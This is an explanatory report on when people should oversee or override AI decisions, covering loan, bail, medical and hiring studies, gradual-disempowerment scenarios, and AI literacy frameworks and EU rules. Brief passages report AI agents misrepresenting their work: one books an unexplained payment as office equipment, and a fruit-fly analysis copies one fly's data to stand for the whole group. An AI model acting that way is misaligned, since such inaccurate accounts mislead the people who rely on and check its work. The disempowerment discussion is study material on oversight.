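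In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes an experiment in which students who used AI to bring together legal materials later did better than others at applying the rules without AI. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

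These results are consistent with the losses found elsewhere if learning depends on the learner still doing the thinking. A school mathematics experiment that Yao summarises tested this directly. Students with ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints also improved practice results, without lowering exam results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which tested people on logic puzzles before and after they had access to AI, also links weaker learning to assistance that replaces independent reasoning.

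Supervision may also build skills. The senior patent lawyers improved at reviewing, which is close to what an agent's supervisor does. In the experiment with hidden defects in agent-written code, people fixed more defects once they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, but frequent users of coding agents had no advantage. This suggests that people learn to supervise by finding out what they missed, which may never happen at work, where mistakes can go unnoticed.

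### A conference that tests its authors

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to check whether people understand work that AI may have done for them. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

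STOC's *Author Video Instructions* for the 2027 conference require every paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the results and the main ideas of the proofs. Authors may use AI for the research, the writing and the slides, but not to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

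Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that the conference began asking for these videos in 2020 because of COVID. Reviewers can now use them as evidence of what the authors understand.

A recorded talk is a weaker test than an oral exam, because nobody asks questions and an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote. It also doesn't show whether the author could find a mistake in the proof. Reviewers don't have to watch the talks, and few could watch many of them. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, so even 20-minute videos would total 555 hours. The organisers call the new rules experiments and will announce the accepted papers on 1 February 2027.

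## When the machine decides better alone, is there still reason for a person to decide?

There is often still reason for a person to decide, but the reason is seldom accuracy. When an AI system makes a certain kind of decision better than people do, letting a person overrule it usually makes the results worse. The better reasons for human involvement concern fairness to the people affected, accountability and power. People can do a good deal for these by setting the rules and hearing appeals, but little by merely approving each decision.

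### When an override helps

Suppose an AI system answers yes or no to 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. A loan officer overrules it in 150 cases, where the system was right 105 times (70%) and wrong 45 times. Because there are only two possible answers, the officer corrects 45 errors and creates 105, so accuracy falls from 90% to 84%.

The officer in this example is good at spotting doubtful cases. The system was wrong in 30% of the applications the officer picked, compared with 10% of all applications. But overriding a yes-or-no decision raises accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If a person overrides a share *s* of all cases, and the system is right in a share *q* of those, accuracy changes by *s*(1 − 2*q*). Here the officer's overrides lower accuracy by six percentage points, since 0.15 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.06.

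The condition becomes harder to meet as systems improve. At 90% accuracy, the system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and an officer who overrules more than 200 cases lowers accuracy even if they catch every error. At 99% accuracy, the system makes ten errors and the limit falls to 20 cases, so an officer who still overrules 150 will lower accuracy.

The threshold can change when there are more than two possible answers or when some errors are worse than others. A doctor who rightly rejects the system's diagnosis, for example, may replace it with another wrong one. And if paying a fraudulent invoice costs nine times as much as delaying a genuine one, it makes sense to stop any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud. A reviewer who is usually wrong can therefore still be useful if the mistakes they prevent are much worse than the ones they make.

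### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In many American courts, judges see an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk before they decide on bail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

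According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of how someone will behave before trial. Both groups could draw on facts that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges picked the useful ones. The study covered 62 judges, so the successful 10% was about six people.

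Courts can't easily work out which judges these are. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the records can't show whether jailing them was a mistake. Researchers get around this by studying courts that randomly assign cases to strict and lenient judges. In one such study from 2018, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, a simulated algorithm could have cut crime (mostly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%.

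The effects in real courts have been much smaller. In the first randomised field trial, judges who received an algorithm's advice followed it 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. The same research team found that the algorithm alone made more errors than the judges did alone. A court or employer therefore has to establish that its system decides better than its staff before it considers removing them from the decision.

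### What happens when people and AI combine

Most research on this question before 2024 involved AI that classified or predicted rather than generated text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

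The average combines opposite effects. When people alone did better than the AI, combining the two improved on the people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Combining them also lowered performance on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. It seemed to improve performance on creative tasks such as writing, although that gain was small enough to be due to chance.

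Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the split. The AI was 73% accurate in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust the AI. That would explain why participants improved on the AI's answers about birds but made its answers about reviews worse. It also means people are least able to correct an AI system on the tasks where it outperforms them.

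In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI, covering 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier one. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer above about 70% of people without AI. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, so the newer technology has not removed the problem.

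Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included the AI working alone, so the second figure comes from a small part of the evidence. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results still agree closely with the earlier ones, which people compiled by hand.

Encouragingly, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled a different part of the task than when both worked on all of it. This is a correlation across studies, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it fits the override arithmetic, since a person doing a separate part of the work isn't second-guessing a better decision-maker.

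### Doctors who turn down correct advice

Some of the clearest recent comparisons come from medicine. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 rare diseases, then looked at a model's suggestions and tried again. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which the AI and the clinician each assessed a case and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed.

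| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Rare bone and joint diseases, mid-career doctors | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% |
| Rare bone and joint diseases, senior doctors | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% |
| General diagnosis with a joint summary | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

The kidney trial counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three, while the orthopaedic study counted only the first choice, so scores can't be compared across rows. Within each row, doctors scored higher with AI than without it, and the AI alone scored higher still, although in the last trial its lead over the assisted clinicians was small enough to be due to chance.

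Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded 178 cases in which the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw a mistaken suggestion. Automation bias therefore explains very little of the gap between the doctors and the model, which came mostly from doctors keeping their own wrong answers.

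An earlier trial with 50 physicians found almost no benefit from access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Results have improved since then, but this may be due as much to how researchers presented the advice as to the models.

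None of this shows that a hospital should let a model diagnose patients alone. A written case contains tidy information about one disease, while a real patient may forget a symptom or have three conditions at once. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat human clinicians in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Newer models may do better, but somebody still has to gather the facts. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which comes closer to practice, doctors with AI help reached a correct diagnosis in 75% of simulated consultations, compared with 65% for doctors without it.

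### Do people correct a system that discriminates?

Many people would keep a person in hiring and lending decisions to prevent discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether that works. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes to simulate doing a job. To simulate repaying a loan, they received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to give back.

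The researchers then trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as inputs, and the "fair" ones did not. Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from a fair model and a third saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told both AI-assisted groups which kind of model they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

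The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair model removed that tendency, while the generic model, which strongly favoured men, led them to discriminate against women instead. The professionals also favoured Germans over Italians when they worked alone, and the fair model did not reduce this bias.

However, even when a model clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. They also did not protect the applicants by overruling the AI, because their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it.

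Participants earned money for choosing productive applicants but not for preventing discrimination, which limits what the experiment can show about oversight. Employers create similar incentives, though. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing the company and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations need to monitor the outcomes of the whole process instead of relying on individual reviewers.

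HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar finding from the University of Washington, where people chose candidates to interview after seeing simulated AI advice with different degrees of racial bias. There is less evidence from real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers note in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions.

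The Joint Research Centre's models also show why accuracy alone can't determine whether a person is still needed. The generic models were about 91–92% accurate and the fair ones 84.5%, so an employer who cared only about accuracy would pick a model that discriminates. Someone has to decide that the less accurate model is better, and a prediction model can't do that because the choice depends on what the system is for.

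### A hearing for the individual case

Two people apply for a loan, and each missed three payments last year. One was in hospital and the other forgot. A system with no field for the reason treats them the same, while a loan officer could ask why they missed the payments.

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), Binns argues that only human judgement can provide what he calls individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them. His earlier paper *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) explains why a predictive model cannot do this. A trained model gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features, based on data about similar people in the past. Adding more features makes the groups of similar people smaller, but each person's result still depends on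 their group.

People who face such decisions raise similar objections. In three experiments reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), participants worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and loss of dignity.

A language model can read a letter about a stay in hospital, which solves part of the problem. It still doesn't satisfy Binns's definition, because it relies on patterns in earlier text. But an experienced loan officer also relies on memories of earlier customers, so the definition may exclude most human decisions too. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that someone should be able to consider a fact that the system's designers didn't anticipate.

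People don't always weigh each case individually. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which a simple two-factor rule best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. People can also use discretion unequally. In Virginia, judges who departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Binns himself warns that some people may get a careful hearing while others get only the score.

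An appeal can provide a hearing if the reviewer has time to read the case, is allowed to consider new facts and can change the result. An approver who sees only a score and a button doesn't provide one. Appeals also bring in information that the system didn't have, so the reviewer is more likely to exceed the 50% threshold than someone who rereads the same file.

Appeals mostly correct errors in one direction, since an applicant whom the system wrongly approves has no reason to complain. They also favour people who know how to make a case, and they come after the decision. A late hearing may be good enough for someone refused a credit card, but someone who spends a week in jail before the appeal can't get the week back, so in that case the hearing has to come first.

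### Someone who can give reasons

A person affected by a decision may want to know why it went against them and who is responsible. The most influential philosophical account of this kind of control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
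- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. If a self-driving car brakes for a child because its engineers put pedestrians' safety ahead of speed, it can satisfy the tracking condition even while its passenger reads a book.

A loan officer who signs 200 refusals a day without reading them does not make the system more responsive to reasons. The signature gives an investigator a name, but it doesn't satisfy tracing, because the officer couldn't explain any of the refusals and had little influence over them. Holding that officer responsible would create the moral crumple zone that Passi and Singh describe.

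People's explanations of their own decisions are less reliable than they look. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on American trademark cases in which federal courts said they weighed up to thirteen factors but appeared to use only two. In another study, judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. If asked for their reasons, these judges would have given sincere but misleading answers.

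A published rule can be more transparent. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the main American tools for estimating a defendant's risk, adds up nine factors with rounded weights, so a lawyer can check the sum. The company behind COMPAS, another such tool, reveals little about how its scores work. But even a transparent score shows only that missing an earlier court date added points, not why that should count against someone today.

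Whoever adopted the rule is best placed to answer that question, and can also change the rule. An institution could meet this demand with a named official who defends the rule in public and a reviewer who explains how it applied to a particular case. Neither the official nor the reviewer would need to approve every decision.

### Would people accept the decision?

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that a society may regard human decisions as more legitimate than an algorithm's, and that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle. They also acknowledge that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so their argument supports having people make these decisions more than having people check a machine's.

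Legitimacy also has a practical side. According to research cited in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to see a government's actions as legitimate and to obey the law. Involving a person could therefore be worth some loss of accuracy if it makes a procedure seem fair.

Gaining people's acceptance is the one purpose a nominal approver can serve, at least for a while. People who believe that an official considered their case may accept the result, even if the official only clicked a button. But their acceptance depends on a false belief and may turn to anger when they learn the truth. Wilson and colleagues' term "humanwashing" fits this use of an approver.

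People can have good reason to accept a machine's decisions when the rules are open and they have a real right to challenge them. Many people pay a tax bill that a computer worked out, because a parliament set the rates and they can dispute the amount. The same people may refuse to let a computer send anyone to prison. A society can reasonably insist that a judge decide prison sentences, but it should know how many extra errors this causes, and the judge should actually make the decision.

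### Keeping power in human hands

The last reason, unlike the others, concerns what happens when institutions hand a great many decisions to machines, not just one. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes a growing anxiety that power is moving from people to machines as governments use machines in welfare, employment and bail.

Kulveit and colleagues take this worry much further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that even incremental AI development could erode human influence over society's main systems to the point of existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In their scenario, ordinary incentives could be enough to cause this, without hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability.

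A bank that replaces its loan officers with a more accurate system may benefit its customers too. If every bank, employer and public agency does the same, each for a good reason, few people may be left who could refuse to carry out a bad policy or who could run the institution without the system. Comparisons of error rates don't measure this loss, since each replacement adds little to it.

The argument is hard to test, and it gives little guidance on which decisions to keep. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for new research, international coordination and comprehensive regulation, which are much broader remedies than having a person sign off on each loan.

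A nominal approver may make this problem worse, because the records show a human name beside each decision the system makes, so the loss of influence is harder to see. People who set the rules still have real power, as long as they understand what the system is doing, can change its aims and can switch it off without halting the institution's work.

A drawback of rule-setting is that it moves power from many people to a few. A thousand officials who can each refuse an unjust order are an obstacle to a bad government, and that obstacle disappears when a central office controls one system instead. This is a strong reason to keep people deciding individual cases in courts, police forces and armies, even if their decisions are somewhat less accurate, but a weak reason to have someone approve credit-card applications.

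### When to take the person out

Some approvals serve none of these purposes. If an agent matches 400 routine transactions more accurately than an accountant, the accountant doesn't need to approve each match. The accountant can correct mistakes later, and nobody is owed a hearing over a match. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, requiring both a person and the automated check to approve each command would have stopped only 0.6 percentage points more of the dangerous commands, while interrupting every user for every harmless one.

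The case for removing a person is strongest under these conditions:

- The organisation can measure whether decisions were right, and the system has been right more often on its own cases.
- The person has no useful information that the system lacks, or can supply it without making the final decision.
- Mistakes are cheap or reversible.
- Nobody affected has a good claim to be heard first, and someone still answers for the rule.

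An employer can find out whether reviewers help by recording the system's answer before the reviewer sees it, then the reviewer's answer, then what happened. If the system was right in most of the cases that reviewers overrode, and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful, the overrides are doing harm. The employer could then withdraw the power to override, or leave it only with reviewers who have a good record. That record needs to be long, because a reviewer whose overrides are right only half the time, and so add nothing, would still get at least six out of ten overrides right more than a third of the time.

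A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, just as a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants the system would reject and see how many repay, though it has to accept some losses. Courts can't experiment so freely with people's liberty or public safety, which is another reason to be slower to remove judges than loan officers.

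A person may still have useful work to do without an approval step. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that systems let users add relevant information, and the people they interviewed thought they were better than AI at judging qualities such as an applicant's manner in an interview. An employer's interviewer could record that assessment before seeing any recommendation, and the system could weigh it with the other evidence. If the assessments turn out to predict nothing, the employer can drop them, and they will not have overridden better evidence.

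A bank could combine these arrangements for small loans. Its system would decide alone, staff would re-examine a random 2% of decisions each month, and a loan officer would hear from any applicant who thinks the form missed something. The officer would see far fewer cases than before and have time to read them.

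## What do AI literacy programmes teach people to do, and does it help?

Most AI literacy programmes teach people to choose a suitable task for AI, write a clear request and check the result. They teach much less about limiting what an agent can do, watching it work or stopping it. Little is known about whether the training works. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) reports that no published evidence shows any programme achieving what EU law requires.

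AI literacy means the knowledge and skills people need to use AI and judge its output. Governments now promote it on a large scale. Velasco and colleagues describe a British plan to train 10 million workers by 2030 and compulsory school courses that reach about 1.8 million pupils in Beijing alone. Many of these workers and pupils will first learn from a course what people are supposed to do when working with AI.

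### The American framework for workers

The US Department of Labor published its AI literacy framework on 13 February 2026. It is voluntary guidance for employers, colleges, job centres and others who design training. The full text, the US Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*, describes a foundation that every worker needs, with most of the emphasis on generative AI. It has five content areas:

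- **Understand AI principles.** Workers learn that AI systems produce output from statistical patterns, can be confidently wrong, and reflect decisions that people made about data and goals.
- **Explore AI uses.** Examples include drafting documents, answering questions, automating data entry and producing forecasts that inform a human decision.
- **Direct AI effectively.** This covers giving context, writing clear prompts, supplying relevant data and asking follow-up questions.
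- **Evaluate AI outputs.** Workers check facts against trusted sources, look for gaps and faulty logic, and decide whether the result suits its purpose.
- **Use AI responsibly.** Workers protect confidential information, follow company policy, take more care when the stakes are higher, and stay accountable for the result.

AI literacy programmes teach workers to supply context, write the prompt, check the output and take responsibility for it. An accountant with this training would know to give the AI the right bank statement, ask for the reconciliation in a useful format, check the totals and keep client data out of public tools. The training would not cover how to stop an agent from paying suppliers, which entries should need approval, or how to find the matches the agent guessed in a log of 400 transactions.

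The framework calls AI tools "amplifiers of human input" whose value depends on the skills of the people who design, manage and use them. This is partly right, since Claude Code users who knew their subject got better results than novices, and the framework sensibly encourages workers to bring their own expertise to the task. But an agent can also add information that its user didn't provide. For example, the accountant's agent proposed to record an unexplained $600 payment as office equipment, though nothing in the accountant's request had suggested that.

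The framework also says that the skill of evaluating outputs ensures workers "remain in control of the process", with AI as "a support tool but not a final authority". That holds for a chatbot, because its answer has no effect until somebody uses it. An agent may have posted an entry or deleted a file before anyone evaluates its work. Checking the output can also miss a bad method. The fruit-fly analysis that copied one fly's data to represent the whole group would probably have passed all the framework's tests, because the numbers were accurate, complete and in the right format.

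The framework never mentions AI agents. The closest it comes is listing "managing and building AI systems" as advanced skills that some jobs require beyond basic literacy. This treats supervision as a specialist skill, although many people who aren't programmers already use agents.

#### How the department wants people to learn

Seven principles cover how to deliver the training. Programmes should let people learn by doing, teach in the context of a real job, build human skills such as critical thinking, deal with obstacles such as poor internet access, offer routes to further study, prepare managers and trainers, and update their material often.

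These principles suit agents better than the content does. Under the first, trainees compare AI-generated work with people's work, including their own earlier work, and get live feedback as they practise. Feedback also seemed to help people find hidden defects in agent-written code. A trainer could easily adapt the exercise by giving trainees the record of a finished agent run, asking them to find the mistake, and then showing them what they missed.

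The department describes the framework as a starting point that will change as AI does. Its principle of frequent updates is a reason to add agents to the framework.

### What the school framework adds

The OECD and European Union's framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), is for primary and secondary schools, but it covers more of a supervisor's job. The OECD and European Commission released a draft in May 2025, took comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries, and launched the final text on 18 June 2026.

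The OECD and European Commission's *Interactive AILit Framework* lists 19 competences, each with basic, intermediate and advanced levels, in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The managing domain is meant to teach pupils to "divide work intentionally between humans and AI". Its four competences range from deciding whether to use AI at all to monitoring it through a project.

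In one exercise, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to a corner of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choice and can change corners if somebody persuades them. In a harder exercise, teams make the same product twice, once with AI and once without. Before the AI version, they decide which steps to hand over. Afterwards they compare the results, revise the division of work and explain what difference it made.

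Pupils at the advanced level of the last competence set checkpoints, compare progress with success criteria and change who does what when the work goes wrong. In the example, a team working on a public awareness campaign pauses to ask whether the AI's messages suit the audience. Younger pupils watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when a person should overrule the car.

In another exercise, pupils think of ideas alone before they look at the AI's suggestions, then discuss how those suggestions affected their confidence and originality. This is a form of the deliberate friction that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for supervisors.

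A pupil who reached the advanced level would therefore have practised more of an agent supervisor's work than an adult who had covered all five American content areas. But the exercises mostly assume that the AI takes no action while the team thinks. None of the 19 competences covers what an AI system is allowed to do or how to reverse an action it has taken.

The framework also gives pupils a weak reason for keeping some work to themselves. Its background notes state that AI lacks "critical thinking, context and originality", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that AI now helps to solve open problems in theoretical computer science. Pupils who keep a task because AI can't do it will need another reason once it can. The framework does include other reasons, since it also asks pupils to consider fairness, accountability and their own learning.

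UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published its own AI competency frameworks in 2024. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), the web edition of the brief by Velasco and colleagues, describes them as comparable and also focused on schools.

### A developer's course

Anthropic offers a free-standing programme called AI Fluency, which it developed with Joseph Feller of University College Cork and Rick Dakan of Ringling College. *The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025) sets out four competencies: delegation, description, discernment and diligence. Description means explaining a goal so that the AI does something useful. Discernment means judging the AI's output and behaviour, and diligence means taking responsibility for how one uses it.

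The scheme covers agents, at least in outline. It distinguishes three ways of working with AI. In automation, AI carries out a specific instruction. In augmentation, a person and AI think together. In agency, a person configures AI to perform future tasks independently, as when an accountant sets up an agent to reconcile the accounts every night. According to Coursera's course listing, *AI Fluency*, the course applies all four competencies to all three ways of working.

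The lesson titles include project planning, prompting techniques and a "Description-Discernment loop", in which users alternate between instructing the AI and judging its work. No title mentions permissions, activity logs or stopping a run, although the lessons on delegation could cover some of this.

| | Dividing the work | Setting limits | Monitoring | Deciding against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
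| US Department of Labor | Matching AI to suitable tasks | Mainly what data to enter and company rules | Checks of the output | Some, through recognising where human input is essential |
| OECD and European Commission | Yes, step by step | Checkpoints, but no permissions | Yes, against criteria for success | Yes, as the first step |
| Dakan and Feller | Yes, as one of four competencies | Configuring AI for future tasks | Judging behaviour as well as output | No separate lesson |

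Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* also measured how often 11 of the behaviours the course promotes appeared in 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic reports that users refined the answer through further exchanges in 85.7% of conversations, clarified their goal before asking for help in 51.1%, gave examples of what they wanted in 41.1% and specified a format in 30%.

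Some conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document or a piece of code. In these, users gave more direction and did less checking than in other conversations:

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Provided examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the result | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
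| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Asked the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

Part of the drop in checking may be an artefact of the method, because checks made outside the conversation, such as running a program on one's own computer or reading a report with a colleague, don't appear in the data. The study also doesn't compare people who took a course with people who didn't, so it doesn't measure the effect of training. It does suggest that training should concentrate on questioning what the AI makes, since people already tend to give more direction when it is making something for them but become less likely to question the result.

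### What EU law asks of employers

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that develop AI systems (providers) or use them in their work (deployers) to take measures on AI literacy. Velasco and colleagues call this the first duty of its kind to cover a whole economy. The duty applies to AI systems of every risk level, so it also covers the many office agents that fall outside the stricter rules for hiring, credit and other sensitive uses.

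The original duty applied from 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. It required organisations to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and anyone else who operated AI systems on their behalf had "a sufficient level of AI literacy" (quoted in Whittaker, *AI literacy*). The Act did not say what level was sufficient, but organisations had to consider what these people already knew, where they would use the systems and whom the systems would affect.

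In November 2025, the European Commission proposed removing the duty from companies. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that the Commission and national governments would instead have had to encourage companies to improve literacy. The law firm called this one of the most controversial changes in the package.

According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law is a compromise between the purely voluntary version favoured by the Council, which represents national governments, and the more prescriptive one favoured by Parliament. The new Article 4 has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*.

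The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of the same people. They must still consider these people's knowledge and training, the context of use and the people the system affects. The regulation adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission and national governments must help organisations comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

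The old wording, "to their best extent", already allowed an organisation to do its best and fall short, so the legal change is smaller than it may look. The main difference is that the new wording no longer sets a target for how much people should know. Suppose a company gives the people who supervise its agents a one-hour video, and most of them still don't know how to stop a run. An authority could previously ask whether they knew enough for their job, but it would now more naturally ask whether the video was a reasonable measure for those people and that system. A company could still fail this test if it showed the same video to a receptionist and a credit officer.

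Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), which summarises the Commission's guidance on the original duty, says national market surveillance authorities can enforce Article 4 from 2 August 2026. The separate duties to train and equip the people who oversee high-risk systems also remain, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

#### Was it right to soften the duty?

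According to the regulation's preamble, the change was made because strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and were a particular burden for smaller ones. The preamble also states that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it.

Another argument for dropping the word "sufficient" is that an authority can't easily enforce a level of AI literacy that nobody can measure. A vague standard may also mainly benefit companies that sell courses. Velasco and colleagues note that the Commission requires no certificate and doesn't accept a completed course as proof of compliance. They think this has left the training market with no minimum standard of quality, and sellers with a strong incentive to offer courses that only look compliant.

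One objection is that companies gain directly when staff learn to write better prompts, but less obviously when staff learn to interrupt an agent. Interrupting reduces output now, and the harm it prevents may be to a customer or a job applicant rather than the company. Velasco and colleagues similarly say that corporate training aims at productivity, while the law focuses on whether people understand how systems fail. If so, companies left to follow their own priorities will tend to teach prompting when they should be teaching staff how systems fail and when to interrupt them.

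Velasco and colleagues also argue that the amendment reduces companies' legal exposure without making the duty clearer. *EU AI Act* (2026), a statement by the education platform KI-Campus, is more favourable and welcomes the duty's survival in a "pragmatically recalibrated" form. KI-Campus provides AI courses, so it has an obvious interest in keeping the duty.

The target is the more serious loss, because it gave people a reason to find out whether training works. But the old wording had not produced a usable test in its first 18 months. The Commission's practical examples could partly make up for that loss if they show employers how to check what staff can do, as well as which courses to offer.

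### Training matched to the job

Velasco and colleagues propose three levels of training to make the duty more concrete. A person's level depends on how they work with AI, and each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | Who needs it | What they learn | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Everyone, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and general risks | That training took place |
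| Operational | People whose job requires them to use AI | Their system's limits and usual failures, prompting, checking outputs, and when to escalate | Training on each system, with reasons |
| Oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | Monitoring, recognising malfunction and bias, and when and how to intervene | A test of competence, reviewed at least yearly |

This is better than a single course for everybody, because an accountant who uses a chatbot needs different training from an operator who oversees a credit-scoring model. The oversight level also covers knowledge, observation and intervention, three of the four conditions that Passi and Singh set for effective supervision.

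The weakness is that the boundary between the second and third levels follows the law's list of high-risk uses. A coding agent is not legally high-risk just because it can delete a customer database, so its user would normally get operational training, which covers checking outputs but not monitoring or intervening. The same is true of the accountant whose agent can pay suppliers. A better rule would assign oversight training to anyone whose agent can take actions that are damaging or hard to reverse.

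The oversight level is also the only one where the employer must test what people have learned. At the other levels, a record of attendance or training is enough.

### How would anyone know if training worked?

AI literacy programmes usually aim to reduce overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. A course can do this just by making people suspicious of all AI output, so a fair test also has to count how often they reject correct output.

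Suppose a worker reviews 20 results from an agent, of which five are wrong. Before an AI literacy course, the worker accepts all 20 and so judges 15 correctly. After the course, the worker rejects ten, of which four are wrong and six are right. Overreliance has fallen from five accepted errors to one, but the worker now judges only 13 results correctly. The course has helped only if an accepted error does more than 1.5 times as much damage as a needless rejection.

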